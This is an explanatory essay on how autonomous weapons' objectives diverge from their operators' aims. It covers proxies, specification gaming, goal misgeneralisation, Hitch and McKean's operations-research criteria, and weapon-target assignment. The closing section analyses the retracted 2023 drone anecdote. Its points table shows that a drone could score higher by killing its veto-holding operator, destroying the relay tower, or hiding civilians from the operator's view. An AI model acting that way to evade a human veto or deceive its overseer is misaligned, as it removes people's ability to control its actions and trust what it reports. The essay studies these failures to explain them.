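# Autonomous weapons and their operators: how their goals can diverge without malice

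## What a weapon is set to do and what its operator wants

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Navies have used such weapons for decades. The Phalanx, a rapid-fire 20-millimetre gun that serves as a warship's last defence against missiles, went into production in 1978, according to GulfLINK's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*. The U.S. Navy says the gun searches for, detects, evaluates and tracks targets, fires at them, and then checks for a kill, all by itself.

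The goal that people program or train an autonomous weapon to pursue is never exactly what they want. Artificial intelligence researchers use the term "misalignment" for the difference between what a system pursues and what its operator or commander wants. Misalignment can cause a weapon to act against its users' priorities even though none of them intends any harm.

A gun much cruder than the Phalanx might have a single rule: fire at anything closing on the ship faster than 150 metres per second. The crew wants their ship and the ships around it to be safe. That safety is the end, the result someone wants, and firing shells is the means, the action the crew takes to get it. The firing rule is the gun's objective, the rule or score by which a system ranks its possible actions. This gun has only two, fire and hold fire. No sensor measures hostility, so the rule uses speed and heading instead.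 They are a proxy, something measurable that stands in the objective for the end people want.

Suppose a ship's gun is set to fire at any aircraft approaching faster than a threshold speed. It fires on a friendly jet returning low at 200 metres per second but not on an attack drone approaching at 50. Lowering the threshold to 40 would make the gun fire on the drone, but also on every friendly helicopter returning to the ship above that speed. Friendly and hostile speeds overlap, so no threshold separates them, and the crew can only choose which mistake it would rather risk.

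The crew can also add a constraint, which rules out certain actions no matter how highly they would score. If a friendly frigate is sailing to starboard, the crew can block the gun from firing in that direction. The gun then can't hit the frigate, but it also can't fire at a missile coming from starboard.

The operator, here a sailor at a console, launches or supervises the weapon and may be able to veto an attack before it happens. The commander sets the weapon's purpose.

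Let J(a) be the score that the objective gives to action a, and U(a) the worth of the result to the crew. The gun is misaligned if a situation could arise with two actions, a and b, for which J(a) > J(b) but U(a) < U(b). For the friendly jet, a is firing and b is holding fire. A gun with a bad rule can therefore have a clean record for years if no friendly jet comes in fast, because the record is evidence only about the situations that came up.

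### Which weapons count as autonomous

The usual starting point is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". The 2012 edition used "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2023 edition dropped the word "human", though its glossary still defines an operator as a person.

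An autonomous weapon selects its own targets, while a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets an operator has selected. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon picks an individual target or a specific group, such as one particular formation of tanks, and the weapon may then track it, time the shot and steer itself in. A missile sent to find any tank of a particular model is autonomous, because a model of tank is a general class of target rather than a specific group. A weapon that selects its own targets is still autonomous if an operator watches it and can break off the attack; the Pentagon calls this kind operator-supervised.

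The Congressional Research Service points out that the Pentagon classifies weapons mainly by the operator's role rather than by technical sophistication, so a gun from 1978 can count as autonomous while a drone full of machine learning may not. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drone from the defence company Anduril. The drone can run a whole mission alone, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. The drone would change category if its users changed that procedure.

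The definition may change. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that international forums have not agreed on one, and in June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software that fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right, regardless of which drone carries the explosive. That software is a sensible place to study misalignment because it contains the objective.

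### Three kinds of system, and what "pursue" means for each

Saying that a weapon pursues a result means that its actions tend to bring about that result in a range of circumstances. It does not imply that the weapon has wishes or awareness. The mechanism that produces this behaviour differs considerably between designs.

When a weapon follows written engagement rules, its objective is in the code, where anyone with access can read it. Programmers list the conditions for firing, and the weapon fires when its sensors register that those conditions are met. Much like a thermostat set to 20 degrees, it never looks for a new way to reach its goal, so its misalignment comes from conditions the programmers wrote badly or left out.

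Machine learning replaces the list with examples or a score. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, distinguish supervised learning, in which engineers supply data labelled with the correct answers, from reinforcement learning, in which the system acts and gets feedback from its surroundings. That feedback is usually a numerical reward, and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to more of it. Engineers choose the labels or the reward, but they don't write the resulting behaviour and can't simply read it from the numbers that encode it. The reward is also typically used only in training, so the fielded weapon carries just the behaviour that the reward shaped. This can create a second gap, between what the engineers rewarded and what the system learned to pursue.

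A weapon trained by reward can pursue a result in a fuller sense than a thermostat does, because if one path is blocked it may take another, including one that no engineer thought of. Some weapons with learned parts don't work this way. For example, a drone may use a learned image recogniser to feed a hand-written firing rule. The recogniser only classifies images, and the drone's objective is still the written rule.

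A language model is a program that engineers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to follow instructions. A model that directed a weapon would receive its objective in ordinary words, such as "protect the convoy until dusk," and turn it into plans and commands for other software. The goal it pursued would depend on both the order and how training had shaped its response to orders. An operator can describe a goal much more fully in plain language than with a speed threshold, but nobody can check in advance every way a model might act on a sentence.

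This third design lies mostly in the future. Just Security's article discusses "agentic warfare", the company Scale AI's term for systems that plan, test and execute actions in several steps. In the version the article describes, software agents propose courses of action to commanders, and it is unclear how the Pentagon's definitions would classify them. Extending such systems to the weapon itself is already disputed. In February 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic clashed over several issues, including the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

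In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the legal scholar Heller objects to saying that machines decide. He argues that autonomous weapons execute targeting rules that people programmed beforehand, even when nobody foresaw the particular behaviour. He's right that the weapon has no separate will. But his description fits a gun with hand-written targeting rules much better than it fits a system trained by reward. People programmed the procedure that produced such a system's targeting rule, and they might not recognise the rule if they saw it.

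### Four routes by which goals diverge

The examples here are invented. Several come from a short advocacy whitepaper by Colijn and Podar, who offer them as illustrations.

A weapon's objective may be a poor proxy for what its operator wants. Colijn and Podar imagine a system told to reduce the enemy's presence by minimising the sound of gunfire. It starts attacking construction sites and celebratory fireworks, which does reduce the noise, as destroying the microphones would. Researchers call this specification gaming, or reward hacking in systems trained by reward: the system scores well on its stated objective in a way that defeats the purpose. The crude gun errs only when a friendly jet happens to fly past. A system that searches for high-scoring actions is more likely to go wrong, because faking a result is often easier than achieving it, and the search tends to find ways to score well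 without doing what the operator wants.

Sometimes an objective specifies the right result but doesn't restrict the means. In another of Colijn and Podar's scenarios, a drone finds its target in a crowded market and strikes. The target was real and the operator wanted it destroyed, but the objective didn't include the crowd, so the crowd didn't affect the drone's decision. Under such an objective, a strike that kills forty bystanders and has a 91% chance of success ranks above one that kills nobody and has a 90% chance. A constraint on harming bystanders would fix this, but only if someone thought to include it beforehand.

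In goal misgeneralisation, a system trained on a correct objective learns a different goal, and the difference shows only in new conditions. Suppose engineers train a drone in simulation, rewarding it for destroying enemy tanks and penalising it for hitting friendly ones. In every exercise, enemy tanks drive towards the drone's base and friendly tanks drive away from it, so the drone can get a perfect score by attacking any tank that approaches. In the war, friendly tanks retreat towards the base, and the drone attacks them. Its cameras may pick up their markings, but training never taught it to use them. An engineer who checked the reward would find nothing wrong with it. Colijn and Podar's example, a surveillance drone that drifts into tracking aid convoys, is less clear because the drone might simply have misidentified the trucks.

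An operator's priorities can also change after launch. Suppose a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target, takes off an hour before a ceasefire and flies out of radio range. Its operator can't recall it, so it attacks as ordered ten minutes into the ceasefire. Colijn and Podar describe a similar scenario, in which a unit with orders to "defend at all costs" disregards a recall because the recall contradicts its objective. Losing radio contact produces the same result even when a weapon is designed to accept a recall.

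The situation can also change while the operator's priorities stay the same. In Just Security's article, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The brigade's goal is the same, but the target description is now an outdated proxy for it. Commanders give human subordinates a short statement of an operation's purpose, called the commander's intent, to guide them when the plan no longer fits. A lieutenant who knew that the tanks mattered only because they threatened a bridge could work out whether to chase the scattered tanks, but a swarm given only a target description lacks the information to do so.

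### A test for misalignment

If an autonomous gun kills a friendly pilot, misalignment is only one possible explanation. To count as misalignment, the killing must meet three conditions: the system did what people had set it to do, its picture of the world was correct, and its operator would have rejected the result. People can set a system's goal through training as well as programming, so acting on a wrongly learned goal meets the first condition.

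| Explanation | Example with the gun | Did what people set it to do? | Correct picture? | Operator would reject the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | The radar measures a friendly jet's speed and heading correctly, and the gun fires | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mechanical fault | A short circuit fires the gun | No | Irrelevant | Yes |
| Mistaken perception | The radar gives a slow helicopter's speed as 300 metres per second | Yes | No | Yes |
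| Enemy deception | The enemy transmits false echoes, and shells land near a neighbouring ship | Yes | No | Yes |
| Deliberate misuse | The operator turns the gun on to shoot down an airliner | Yes | Yes | No |

The Pentagon's terms don't match these distinctions. The glossary to Directive 3000.09 defines failure to include any inability to perform "as intended or designed", from causes such as coding errors, human error, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations. The test, however, has to pick out weapons that perform as designed but not as intended. The glossary's "unintended engagement" is closer to the last part of the test. It means force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The term does not cover cases where a weapon wrongly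 holds its fire.

Whether a weapon misperceived its target depends on what it represents about that target. The crude gun has no category for "friendly", so it can't have mistaken the jet for an enemy. It measured two quantities correctly and applied its rule. If it had an identification system that labeled the jet hostile, the same death would be a case of mistaken perception. An investigator therefore has to know what the system was measuring to answer the second part of the test. The third part should be judged by what the operator would have said at the time if someone had explained what the weapon was about to do, since anyone regrets a disaster afterwards.

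Real cases mix these causes. A decoy reproduces the proxy, such as a radar signal, without the real target, so a successful deception usually shows that the proxy was weak too. In another case, a sensor error might produce a false track, a badly written rule might make the weapon target it, and the operator might have ten seconds to veto the shot. If the weapon would have fired even with correct information, its objective is at fault, whatever else went wrong.

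### What "without malice" claims

The claim is that a weapon's goal can diverge from its operator's without anyone intending to harm the operator or bystanders. A speed threshold of 150 metres per second is enough, even if the programmers care about life, the crew is careful, and the machine has no hostility or urge to survive.

That is a claim about causes, and people may still be to blame. People chose the threshold, approved the tests, and switched the gun on while friendly jets were nearby. Heller goes further, arguing that when an autonomous weapon kills, the human who determined which kinds of people and objects it would target has decided to kill. He thinks the "accountability gaps" are much overstated.

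His formula holds best where people wrote the rule. In the training example, nobody decided that the drone would attack retreating friendly tanks. If anyone is at fault, it is for carelessness, because the exercises never included friendly tanks driving home and the drone's tests left them out too. People may also knowingly accept a gap between what a weapon is set to do and what they want. A captain who expects missiles within the hour might leave the gun on automatic, knowing that it will fire on any fast aircraft, because he judges the risk worth taking. If the gun then kills a friendly pilot, it was misaligned by the test and nobody wished the pilot harm, but the captain can still be asked to justify the choice.

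## Operations research: choosing the wrong measure of success

Military analysts described this problem in the 1950s, before any weapon could learn. They worked in operations research, a field that grew up during the Second World War, when scientists began using data and mathematics to advise commanders on questions such as how many escorts a convoy needed. Roland McKean and Charles Hitch worked in the field as economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. They thought analysts took great care in calculating which plan scored best but far too little in choosing how to score the plans.

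A commander could reject a recommendation based on an analyst's calculation, but an autonomous weapon does the same kind of calculation and fires without this check.

### A stand-in for the end

*Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research* (McKean, 1953) defines operations research as the use of scientific method to choose among alternative means to our ends. The means might be factory layouts, operating procedures or ways of dividing a budget. McKean warned that skill with means is wasted if the end is wrong, as when a football player makes a brilliant 90-yard run to the wrong goal. Even the efficiency of a steam engine depends on which output its owner considers useful. All the energy that goes into an engine comes out in some form, so if every form counted as useful, every engine would be 100% efficient.

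In real problems, no analyst can forecast how much profit or welfare each plan would produce and recommend the one that produces the most. Analysts instead use what McKean calls a "proximate" criterion, something they can measure and hope will rise and fall with what they care about. McKean's running example is a machinery firm choosing how to deliver parts to its customers. The firm wants profit, but its researchers can't trace the effect of each delivery method on future sales, so they look for the cheapest way to deliver within 48 hours. Delivery cost is a proxy for profit, just as speed and heading are proxies for hostility in the crude ship's gun.

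The goal may not be well defined either. One policy might bring the firm more profit this year but less next year, while another might bring more every year but with a greater risk of huge losses. The goal "maximise profit" isn't enough to choose between them, because the choice also depends on the managers' attitudes to risk and delay, which nobody has written down. An order to protect a fleet is incomplete in the same way, since it doesn't specify how much risk to one ship is acceptable for the sake of another.

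McKean illustrated a bad criterion with a joke about a motorcycle policeman outside Chicago. A motorist he kept catching had his car modified to do 120 miles an hour. On their next chase, the policeman was closing in when the motorist sped out of sight. Bystanders revived the policeman beside a tree and a smashed motorcycle, and he explained that his motorcycle had suddenly stopped, so he had got off to see what was wrong. He had been judging his own motion by the gap between the two vehicles. That gap widens suddenly if the motorcycle stops or if the car speeds up, so he couldn't tell from the gap alone which had happened.

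In *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, Hitch (1953) wrote that analysts usually chose the first plausible criterion that came to mind. If several came to mind, they tried them all and compromised among the results, or let a commander compromise. Hitch compared calculating with the wrong criterion to answering the wrong question. In *Professor Koopman on Fallacies*, a reply to a talk by the mathematician Bernard Koopman on fallacies in the field, Hitch (1956) wrote that in his experience the choice of criterion affected the results of an analysis far more than the choice of mathematical model, although analysts spent their time debating the model.

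Hitch also borrowed two of Koopman's names for bad habits. "Authorititis" is letting the customer choose the criterion, which Hitch thought no self-respecting scientist should allow, because the customer may not understand what the choice implies. "Mechanitis" is using machines as a substitute for hard thinking. Anyone who builds an objective into a weapon risks both. An officer may ask for a system that destroys as many attackers as possible, and engineers may then spend years making it better at that.

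### Incomplete optimisation and suboptimisation

McKean distinguished two ways in which an analysis can fail to find the best plan. He thought one of them, which he called incomplete optimisation, was unavoidable, because analysts compare only some of the possible plans, make only a few assumptions about outside events, and use an imperfect criterion. If a machinery firm's analysts compare railways with the firm's own trucks and never think of air freight, they may miss the best answer. If head office then moves the factory, the option they rejected may turn out to be the better one. McKean saw no general proof that optimising over part of a problem leads towards the real goal, and he said some partial optimisations may do worse than flipping coins.

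Suboptimisation is a special case that comes from the division of labour. The top of an organisation can't decide everything, so lower levels choose among narrower options, each with its own test of success. A department can then improve its own score and leave the organisation worse off. A production department that minimises cost per unit may reduce the firm's profit, and so may a foreman who minimises rejected parts. McKean thinks the problem is worse in government offices, because they usually have no measure like profit to check against. An office might judge itself by the number of letters written per typist.

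McKean was especially suspicious of ratios such as that one. Suppose four slow drones and four fast missiles are approaching an air-defence battery that has eight interceptors. An interceptor has a 0.9 chance of stopping a drone and a 0.5 chance of stopping a missile. If the battery fires once at each drone and ignores the missiles, it can expect 3.6 kills from four shots, or 0.9 per shot. If it fires once at every target, it can expect 5.6 kills from eight shots, or 0.7 per shot. A battery that maximises kills per shot will therefore let all four missiles through and leave four interceptors unused. McKean's general advice was to maximise gains minus costs instead of dividing one by the other.

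That advice only helps if someone counts the costs properly, and a lower level tends to count only its own. If the machinery firm's delivery department moves some loads onto its own trucks, other departments may have to pay for part-filled railway wagons. McKean compared this with a factory that burns soft coal and leaves its neighbours with higher laundry bills. A similar error is to treat equipment already in stock as free. Its cost is whatever it could have done elsewhere, and he thought this point particularly important in military operations, where few market prices show that cost. If a weapon's objective counts only kills in the present attack, it gives no weight to the interceptors used. The weapon will fire its last interceptor for a tiny improvement in the score and have none left for a second wave.

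Economists had long studied the difference between what an action costs the person who takes it and what it costs everyone. *Combat Problems, Weapon Systems, and the Theory of Allocation*, a follow-up to Hitch's 1953 article, applied the standard tools of economics to allocating resources within an army. It quoted his remark that economics was the only discipline he knew of that had tried to explore how lower-level and higher-level criteria are related.

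One economic remedy is to charge lower levels of an organisation for what they use. The US Navy had begun selling military units clothing, printing and sea transport that it had previously provided free. McKean thought that soldiers who bought uniforms from an allowance would look after them, as the Defense Department wanted. He was more doubtful about having them buy rifles and grenades from the same allowance, since they might then economise on the wrong things. A penalty in an autonomous weapon's objective works in a similar way, and a badly chosen penalty can replace one loophole with another.

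McKean's rule was that people working at a low level should use the test that top executives would use if they examined the problem themselves. An autonomous weapon is at the lowest level of an organisation with many levels. It chooses among a few actions using a test that someone else set earlier, and most of the effects fall on other people.

Even an objective set at the top of the organisation may be the wrong measure of success. Hitch (1960), in *On the Choice of Objectives in Systems Studies*, argued that means and ends are not essentially different in a hierarchy of objectives. Stopping a missile is the battery's end, but for the air base's commander it is a means of keeping the runway open, which is in turn a means of flying missions.

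### The ships in harbour

Hitch's best example comes from anti-submarine warfare. Escort ships form a protective screen around a convoy of merchant ships, and analysts had proposed judging the screen by the probability that it keeps enemy submarines from getting through. Hitch saw in this measure "the familiar marks of casual selection", because the way to minimise penetrations is probably to keep all the ships in harbour.

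An analyst could forbid that by adding a constraint that the ships must sail. The criterion then favours extremely dense screens. But a navy has a limited number of escorts, so dense screens mean few screens, and the navy may not be able to move enough shipping across the Atlantic. The analyst could add another constraint to deal with that.

Suppose a navy has 60 escorts, and each one in a screen has an independent 10% chance of stopping a submarine. Every convoy has 40 merchant ships and faces one submarine, which sinks four ships if it gets through. If all 60 escorts protect a single convoy, they stop the submarine 99.8% of the time. If ten escorts protect each of six convoys, each screen stops its submarine only 65% of the time. The single convoy scores higher on the criterion but delivers only 40 ships, while the six convoys lose about eight ships on average and deliver 232.

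Now suppose that the analyst requires at least two convoys to sail. The best-scoring plan will have exactly two, and if he requires three, it will have exactly three. By setting the minimum, he therefore decides how many convoys sail, and the criterion does not help him make that decision. Hitch warned his colleagues to beware of criteria that need repeated constraints to keep them from giving absurd results. He did not object to constraints as such, but needing one after another is a sign that the criterion leaves out the purpose of the operation.

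He concluded from the example that the criteria for a low-level problem must be consistent with higher-level criteria. The navy used anti-submarine formations to increase the flow of war shipping, so a good criterion for judging them has to include that flow. In the invented example, counting the ships that arrive gives the right answer without a constraint against staying in port, because ships in port deliver nothing.

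In the real Atlantic, the Allies could also make convoys larger. In 1941 and 1942, packs of German submarines sank about as many ships per attack from a large convoy as from a small one, so a large convoy lost a smaller share of its ships. A large convoy was also only slightly easier to spot, according to Naval Gazing's *OR in the Atlantic*, and losses fell as the number of escorts rose. Larger convoys therefore let the Allies give each convoy more escorts and still move plenty of shipping. The invented example misses this solution because it fixes every convoy at 40 ships, an incomplete optimisation that a better criterion wouldn't have corrected.

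Hitch also pointed out that nearly every practical anti-submarine problem involves both protecting ships and sinking submarines. He rejected finding the best formation for each aim and then somehow combining the two. He wanted analysts to find a common measure that covered both aims or, failing that, to look for a formation that did nearly as well as possible on each. That search might lead them to invent a formation that wasn't on the original list.

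### Guns on merchant ships

Wartime analysts had already dealt with a real case like Hitch's hypothetical convoy. Early in the Second World War, aircraft seriously damaged many British merchant ships in the Mediterranean. Britain put anti-aircraft guns and crews on some of the ships. The programme was expensive, the guns were needed elsewhere, and merchant crews got little training with them. People argued for nearly a year about whether to continue it.

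Analysts found from the records that the gunners had shot down the attacking plane in only about 4% of attacks. By that measure the guns were hardly worth installing. The analysts then realised that they had the wrong measure, because the guns were there to protect the ships. Gunfire that never hits a plane can still keep it at a distance and spoil the pilot's aim. Naval Gazing reports that in level bombing attacks, a ship had a 25% chance of being sunk if it didn't fire and a 10% chance if it did. The analysts reckoned that the guns more than paid for themselves if they cut the chance of sinking by more than half. By these figures they cut it by 60%, which settled the argument in favour of the guns.

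The comparison wasn't an experiment, and the ships that didn't fire included some that had guns. A crew caught by surprise may fail to fire and may also be an easier target, so surprise may account for part of the difference between 25% and 10%. A factor of 2.5 is close enough to the break-even point that a moderate bias of this kind could change the conclusion about whether the guns were worth their cost. The original measure would still be wrong, because it would count a gun as a failure when a plane turned away without dropping its bombs, even though the ship had been fully protected.

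The choice of measure would matter more if the gun were autonomous. A gun designed to shoot down as many planes as possible should probably save its ammunition until a plane comes close enough to hit, while a gun designed to protect the ship should open fire early enough to disturb the bombing run. Even with the same parts and radar, the two guns would behave differently from the first day of use.

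The Allies had a similar choice of measures for their own aircraft. In the second half of 1942, Allied bombers flew about 1,100 flights against submarine bases on the Bay of Biscay and sank no submarines in port. The raids were worthless if measured by submarines sunk, but analysts estimated that damage to repair facilities had reduced the time German submarines spent at sea by 15 submarine-months. A submarine on patrol was then sinking about 0.8 ships a month, so the raids had saved about 12 ships, or roughly one for every hundred flights.

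For every hundred flights, patrols over the bay sank about half a submarine and saved four or five ships. Flights that protected convoys already under threat saved about 30 ships per hundred. These numbers are rough, but measuring everything in ships saved let the analysts compare three very different jobs. They also found that the saving fell to about three ships per hundred flights if aircraft had to escort every convoy all the time because nobody knew which one the submarines would threaten.

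Armed forces have kept making this sort of mistake, most notoriously with body counts. In the early 1960s, *Critique of Air Defense Measures of Effectiveness* checked the usual measures for air defence against the mission and gave examples of wrong conclusions that analysts had drawn from convenient measures.

### Two interceptors and two attackers

In a simple air defence example, a defender has two interceptors, each with an independent 0.8 chance of destroying its target. Unless stopped, attacker A will hit a runway worth 2 and attacker B will hit a hospital worth 20. The system's designers scored attackers by type. A is a fast, expensive missile and scores 10, while B is a cheap drone and scores 1.

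If both interceptors go after A, the chance that both miss is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so they destroy A with probability 0.96, for an expected score of 9.6. But nothing stops the drone, so the expected loss is 20 for the hospital plus 0.04 × 2 for the runway, or 20.08. The same arithmetic applies to the other two plans.

| Plan | Expected score destroyed | Expected loss to the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Both interceptors at A | 9.6 | 20.08 |
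| One at each | 8.8 | 4.4 |
| Both at B | 0.96 | 2.8 |

A system that maximises the score sends both interceptors at the missile, while one that minimises loss sends both at the drone. The two objectives rank the three plans in opposite orders, so the plan with the best score is the worst one for the people on the ground. The score-maximising system leaves the hospital undefended even though its sensors have correctly located both attackers, its arithmetic is correct, and no enemy has deceived anyone.

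The designers might try to fix this by requiring at least one interceptor to go after anything heading for a hospital. The system would then send one interceptor at each target, because that scores 8.8, while sending both at the hospital-bound drone scores 0.96. The expected loss falls from 20.08 to 4.4, still well above the loss under the best plan. The designers could instead require two interceptors for any hospital. That works here but fails when two drones head for two hospitals, because the battery would need four interceptors and has only two. Hitch warned about this kind of repeated patching.

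Correcting the attackers' scores works better. If A scores 2 and B scores 20, matching the worth of the places they threaten, the three plans have expected scores of 1.92, 17.6 and 19.2. Each expected score equals 22, the total worth of the runway and the hospital, minus the plan's expected loss, so the plan with the highest expected score also has the lowest expected loss.

Researchers have studied this problem, which they call the weapon-target assignment problem, since 1958, according to Kline's *Real-Time Heuristics and Metaheuristics for Static and Dynamic Weapon Target Assignments* (2018). Its objective has two main forms, which Hosein and Athans call target-based and asset-based in *Preferential Defense Strategies. Part I* (1990). In this literature, the "targets" are the incoming attackers, because the defender shoots at them.

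The target-based form gives each attacker i a value Vᵢ. If qᵢ is the chance that the attacker survives all the interceptors sent against it, the defender minimises

Σᵢ Vᵢ qᵢ.

The asset-based form gives values to the places that the defender wants to protect. For an asset k worth Wₖ, the defender maximises

Σₖ Wₖ ∏ᵢ (1 − πᵢ qᵢ),

where the product runs over the attackers heading for that asset and πᵢ is the chance that attacker i destroys it if nothing stops the attacker. The product is there because an asset survives only if every attacker heading for it fails.

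When each asset faces only one attacker, as in the example, the two forms are equivalent if the attackers are given suitable values. Hosein and Athans describe the target-based problem as a special case of the asset-based one. The difference becomes serious when several attackers head for the same place. Suppose two towns are each worth 10, two attackers are heading for each town, and any attacker that gets through destroys its town. The defender has two interceptors, each with a 0.8 chance of a kill. If he sends one at each of the first town's attackers, that town survives with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and he saves an expected 6.4. If he uses one interceptor to defend each town, he saves nothing, because each town's other attacker still gets through. Both plans destroy 1.6 attackers on average, so a system that counts kills would rate them equally.

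A designer could raise the scores of the attackers heading for the first town, but only by deciding beforehand which town to save. Solving the asset-based form produces that decision. The result is what Hosein and Athans call a preferential defence, in which the defender protects some assets heavily and deliberately leaves others undefended. The target-based form leads to a "subtractive" defence, which destroys as many of the most valuable attackers as it can. An enemy who sends several missiles at each asset in effect exploits a subtractive defence, since at least one missile is likely to get through.

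One reason to use the target-based form is that a preferential defence requires the defender to know where each attacker will land. If he doesn't know, Hosein and Athans say, a subtractive defence is the best he can do. The other reason is that the target-based form is easier to compute, though still hard. Assigning 20 different interceptors among 20 attackers allows 20²⁰ plans, about 10²⁶, and when *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* appeared, no exact method could solve even a target-based problem of that size. Hosein and Athans found the asset-based form considerably harder. A defence system has to finish its calculation before the missile lands, so there is steady pressure to use an objective that the computer can handle, and its users may come to forget the goal it stands for.

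Another simplification is to consider only a single engagement. Kline calls this the static problem and distinguishes it from the dynamic problem, in which the defender may have to fire again at survivors or face a second salvo. In the static problem an unused interceptor has no value, so a system that solves it will fire every interceptor it has. Kline's dissertation develops a method for deciding how many interceptors of each type to hold back, which in effect assigns a value to ammunition in stock, as McKean had recommended in 1953.

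Even the asset-based objective depends on a judgement that the hospital is worth ten times as much as the runway. If the defender's fighters need the runway to meet a second wave heading for the rest of the city, a value of 2 for the runway is far too low. Asset values are therefore proxies too, further up the hierarchy. The best plan can also look like a blunder, and an operator who sees the system ignore a fast missile to fire twice at a cheap drone might well veto the plan.

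### Could a careful analyst avoid the error?

The interceptor example shows that a weapon's goal can diverge from its operator's even if the weapon doesn't learn and has nothing like a mind. A clerk with a pencil could follow the scoring rule and leave the hospital undefended. The example can't show how often real objectives are this bad, because its numbers were picked to make the two objectives disagree. The historical cases can't show this either, because analysts published them for being instructive, and nobody counted the screens and guns for which the first criterion that came to mind was good enough. Hitch's complaint about the casual selection of criteria was also an impression, though one based on long experience.

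Hitch wrote that an analyst has to cut a problem down to a workable size, but can still reach valid and useful conclusions by choosing criteria that are consistent with higher-level objectives. To do that, the analyst needs to recognise the general features of the larger problem but doesn't need to solve it. Hitch admitted that nobody knew how to choose optimal criteria, but he thought that people often knew enough to tell the good ones from the very bad. He allowed that the chance of stopping a submarine might be a good criterion for some tightly constrained low-level problem.

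The merchant-gun case supports him, since the analysts did find their mistake. So does the interceptor example, where better scores remove the error completely. In *The Evil Genie*, an article for US military leaders, Hoecherl suggests a practical test. If you can imagine a bad real-world outcome that scores well, or a good one that scores badly, the metric needs more work. The convoy criterion fails this test because ships in harbour score perfectly.

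Hoecherl, a US Air Force major, also shows how easily educated people fail to apply such a test. One of the Air Force's main readiness measures divides the number of people available to a unit by its number of authorised positions, so a unit can raise its rating by cutting positions. He watched a group assigned to improve readiness at certain units recommend blocking any future growth in their positions to help the numbers recover. He thinks the immediate risk with artificial intelligence is also that "the metric itself is the failure", because a system will solve the problem it was given even when that is the wrong problem.

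Hitch's reply is convincing for advice to commanders but weaker for autonomous weapons. No admiral would have kept the merchant fleet in port because a formula recommended it. When a report gives an absurd answer, the analyst finds a better criterion before anyone acts on it. With an autonomous weapon, an operator may have only seconds to make that correction, or there may be no operator at all. Its designers therefore have to choose a criterion that will work in situations they haven't seen.

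They do have one advantage over Hitch's analysts, because a weapon usually chooses from a short list of actions. They can test its objective in thousands of simulated raids before deployment and have officers review the highest-scoring plans. This would catch the hospital error, provided at least one simulated raid sent a cheap drone towards a hospital.

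## The 2023 drone story and the theory of systems that resist a veto

At a London conference in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, appeared to describe a simulation in which a drone learned to attack the person who could veto its strikes. He later withdrew the claim. But the reasoning in the story holds up under certain assumptions, and parts of the theory behind it are decades older.

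### What Hamilton said and what he took back

Robinson and Bridgewater (2023), in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, reported the talk for the Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference. In Hamilton's account, the drone's task was to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites in a simulation, and a human operator gave the final go or no-go. The drone had earned points in training for destroying sites. Sometimes the operator refused to let it attack a site it had correctly identified, so it lost points. Hamilton said it "killed the operator because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective". The trainers then began deducting points for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

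News sites picked up the story on 1 June. The Society added a correction to its report the next day, according to *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation* (Tuquero, 2023). Hamilton now said that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. He said the Air Force had never run it and had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, real or simulated. He still thought the story described "a plausible outcome" that nobody needed an experiment to foresee. Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, also denied that the service had conducted any such simulation. She told Full Fact that Hamilton had meant his comments as an anecdote (*The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, 2023).

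As Channel 4 noted, the only source for the simulation was Hamilton, and he had taken it back. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* pointed out, however, that press officers at headquarters might not know about an obscure test at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where Hamilton also led a test group. Gizmodo raised the possibility of a cover-up but conceded that it had no evidence. Full Fact could not find out who outside the military had come up with the thought experiment.

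The story is therefore an argument about what a badly designed objective would reward, and its reasoning needs checking. It is not evidence that any drone has attacked its operator, even in a simulation.

### Counting the points

Suppose a drone carries ten missiles and faces ten missile sites, each worth one point. Its operator vetoes 30% of strikes. If the drone obeys, it destroys seven sites and scores 7. If it first fires one missile at the operator, it has nine missiles left and no more vetoes, so it destroys nine sites and scores 9.

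The trainers can deduct points for killing the operator. Any penalty above 2 brings that plan below 7, so obeying scores higher. But the penalty doesn't apply to destroying the tower, which still scores 9.

They could instead give points only for strikes that the operator approved. Killing the operator or destroying his tower would then score 0, because he couldn't approve any strikes after either attack. But the operator bases his decisions on what the drone sends him. Suppose he vetoes three strikes because he can see civilian cars near the sites, and the drone can choose camera angles that hide the cars. If finding those angles takes so long that the drone misses one site, it ends up with nine approved strikes and scores 9.

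| What earns points | Obey | Kill the operator | Destroy the tower | Mislead the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every site destroyed | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Every site destroyed, minus 3 for killing the operator | 7 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Approved strikes only | 7 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The operator enters the calculation only as three lost points, and no term represents hostility. The result would be the same if a tree blocked the drone's view of three sites and one missile would clear it.

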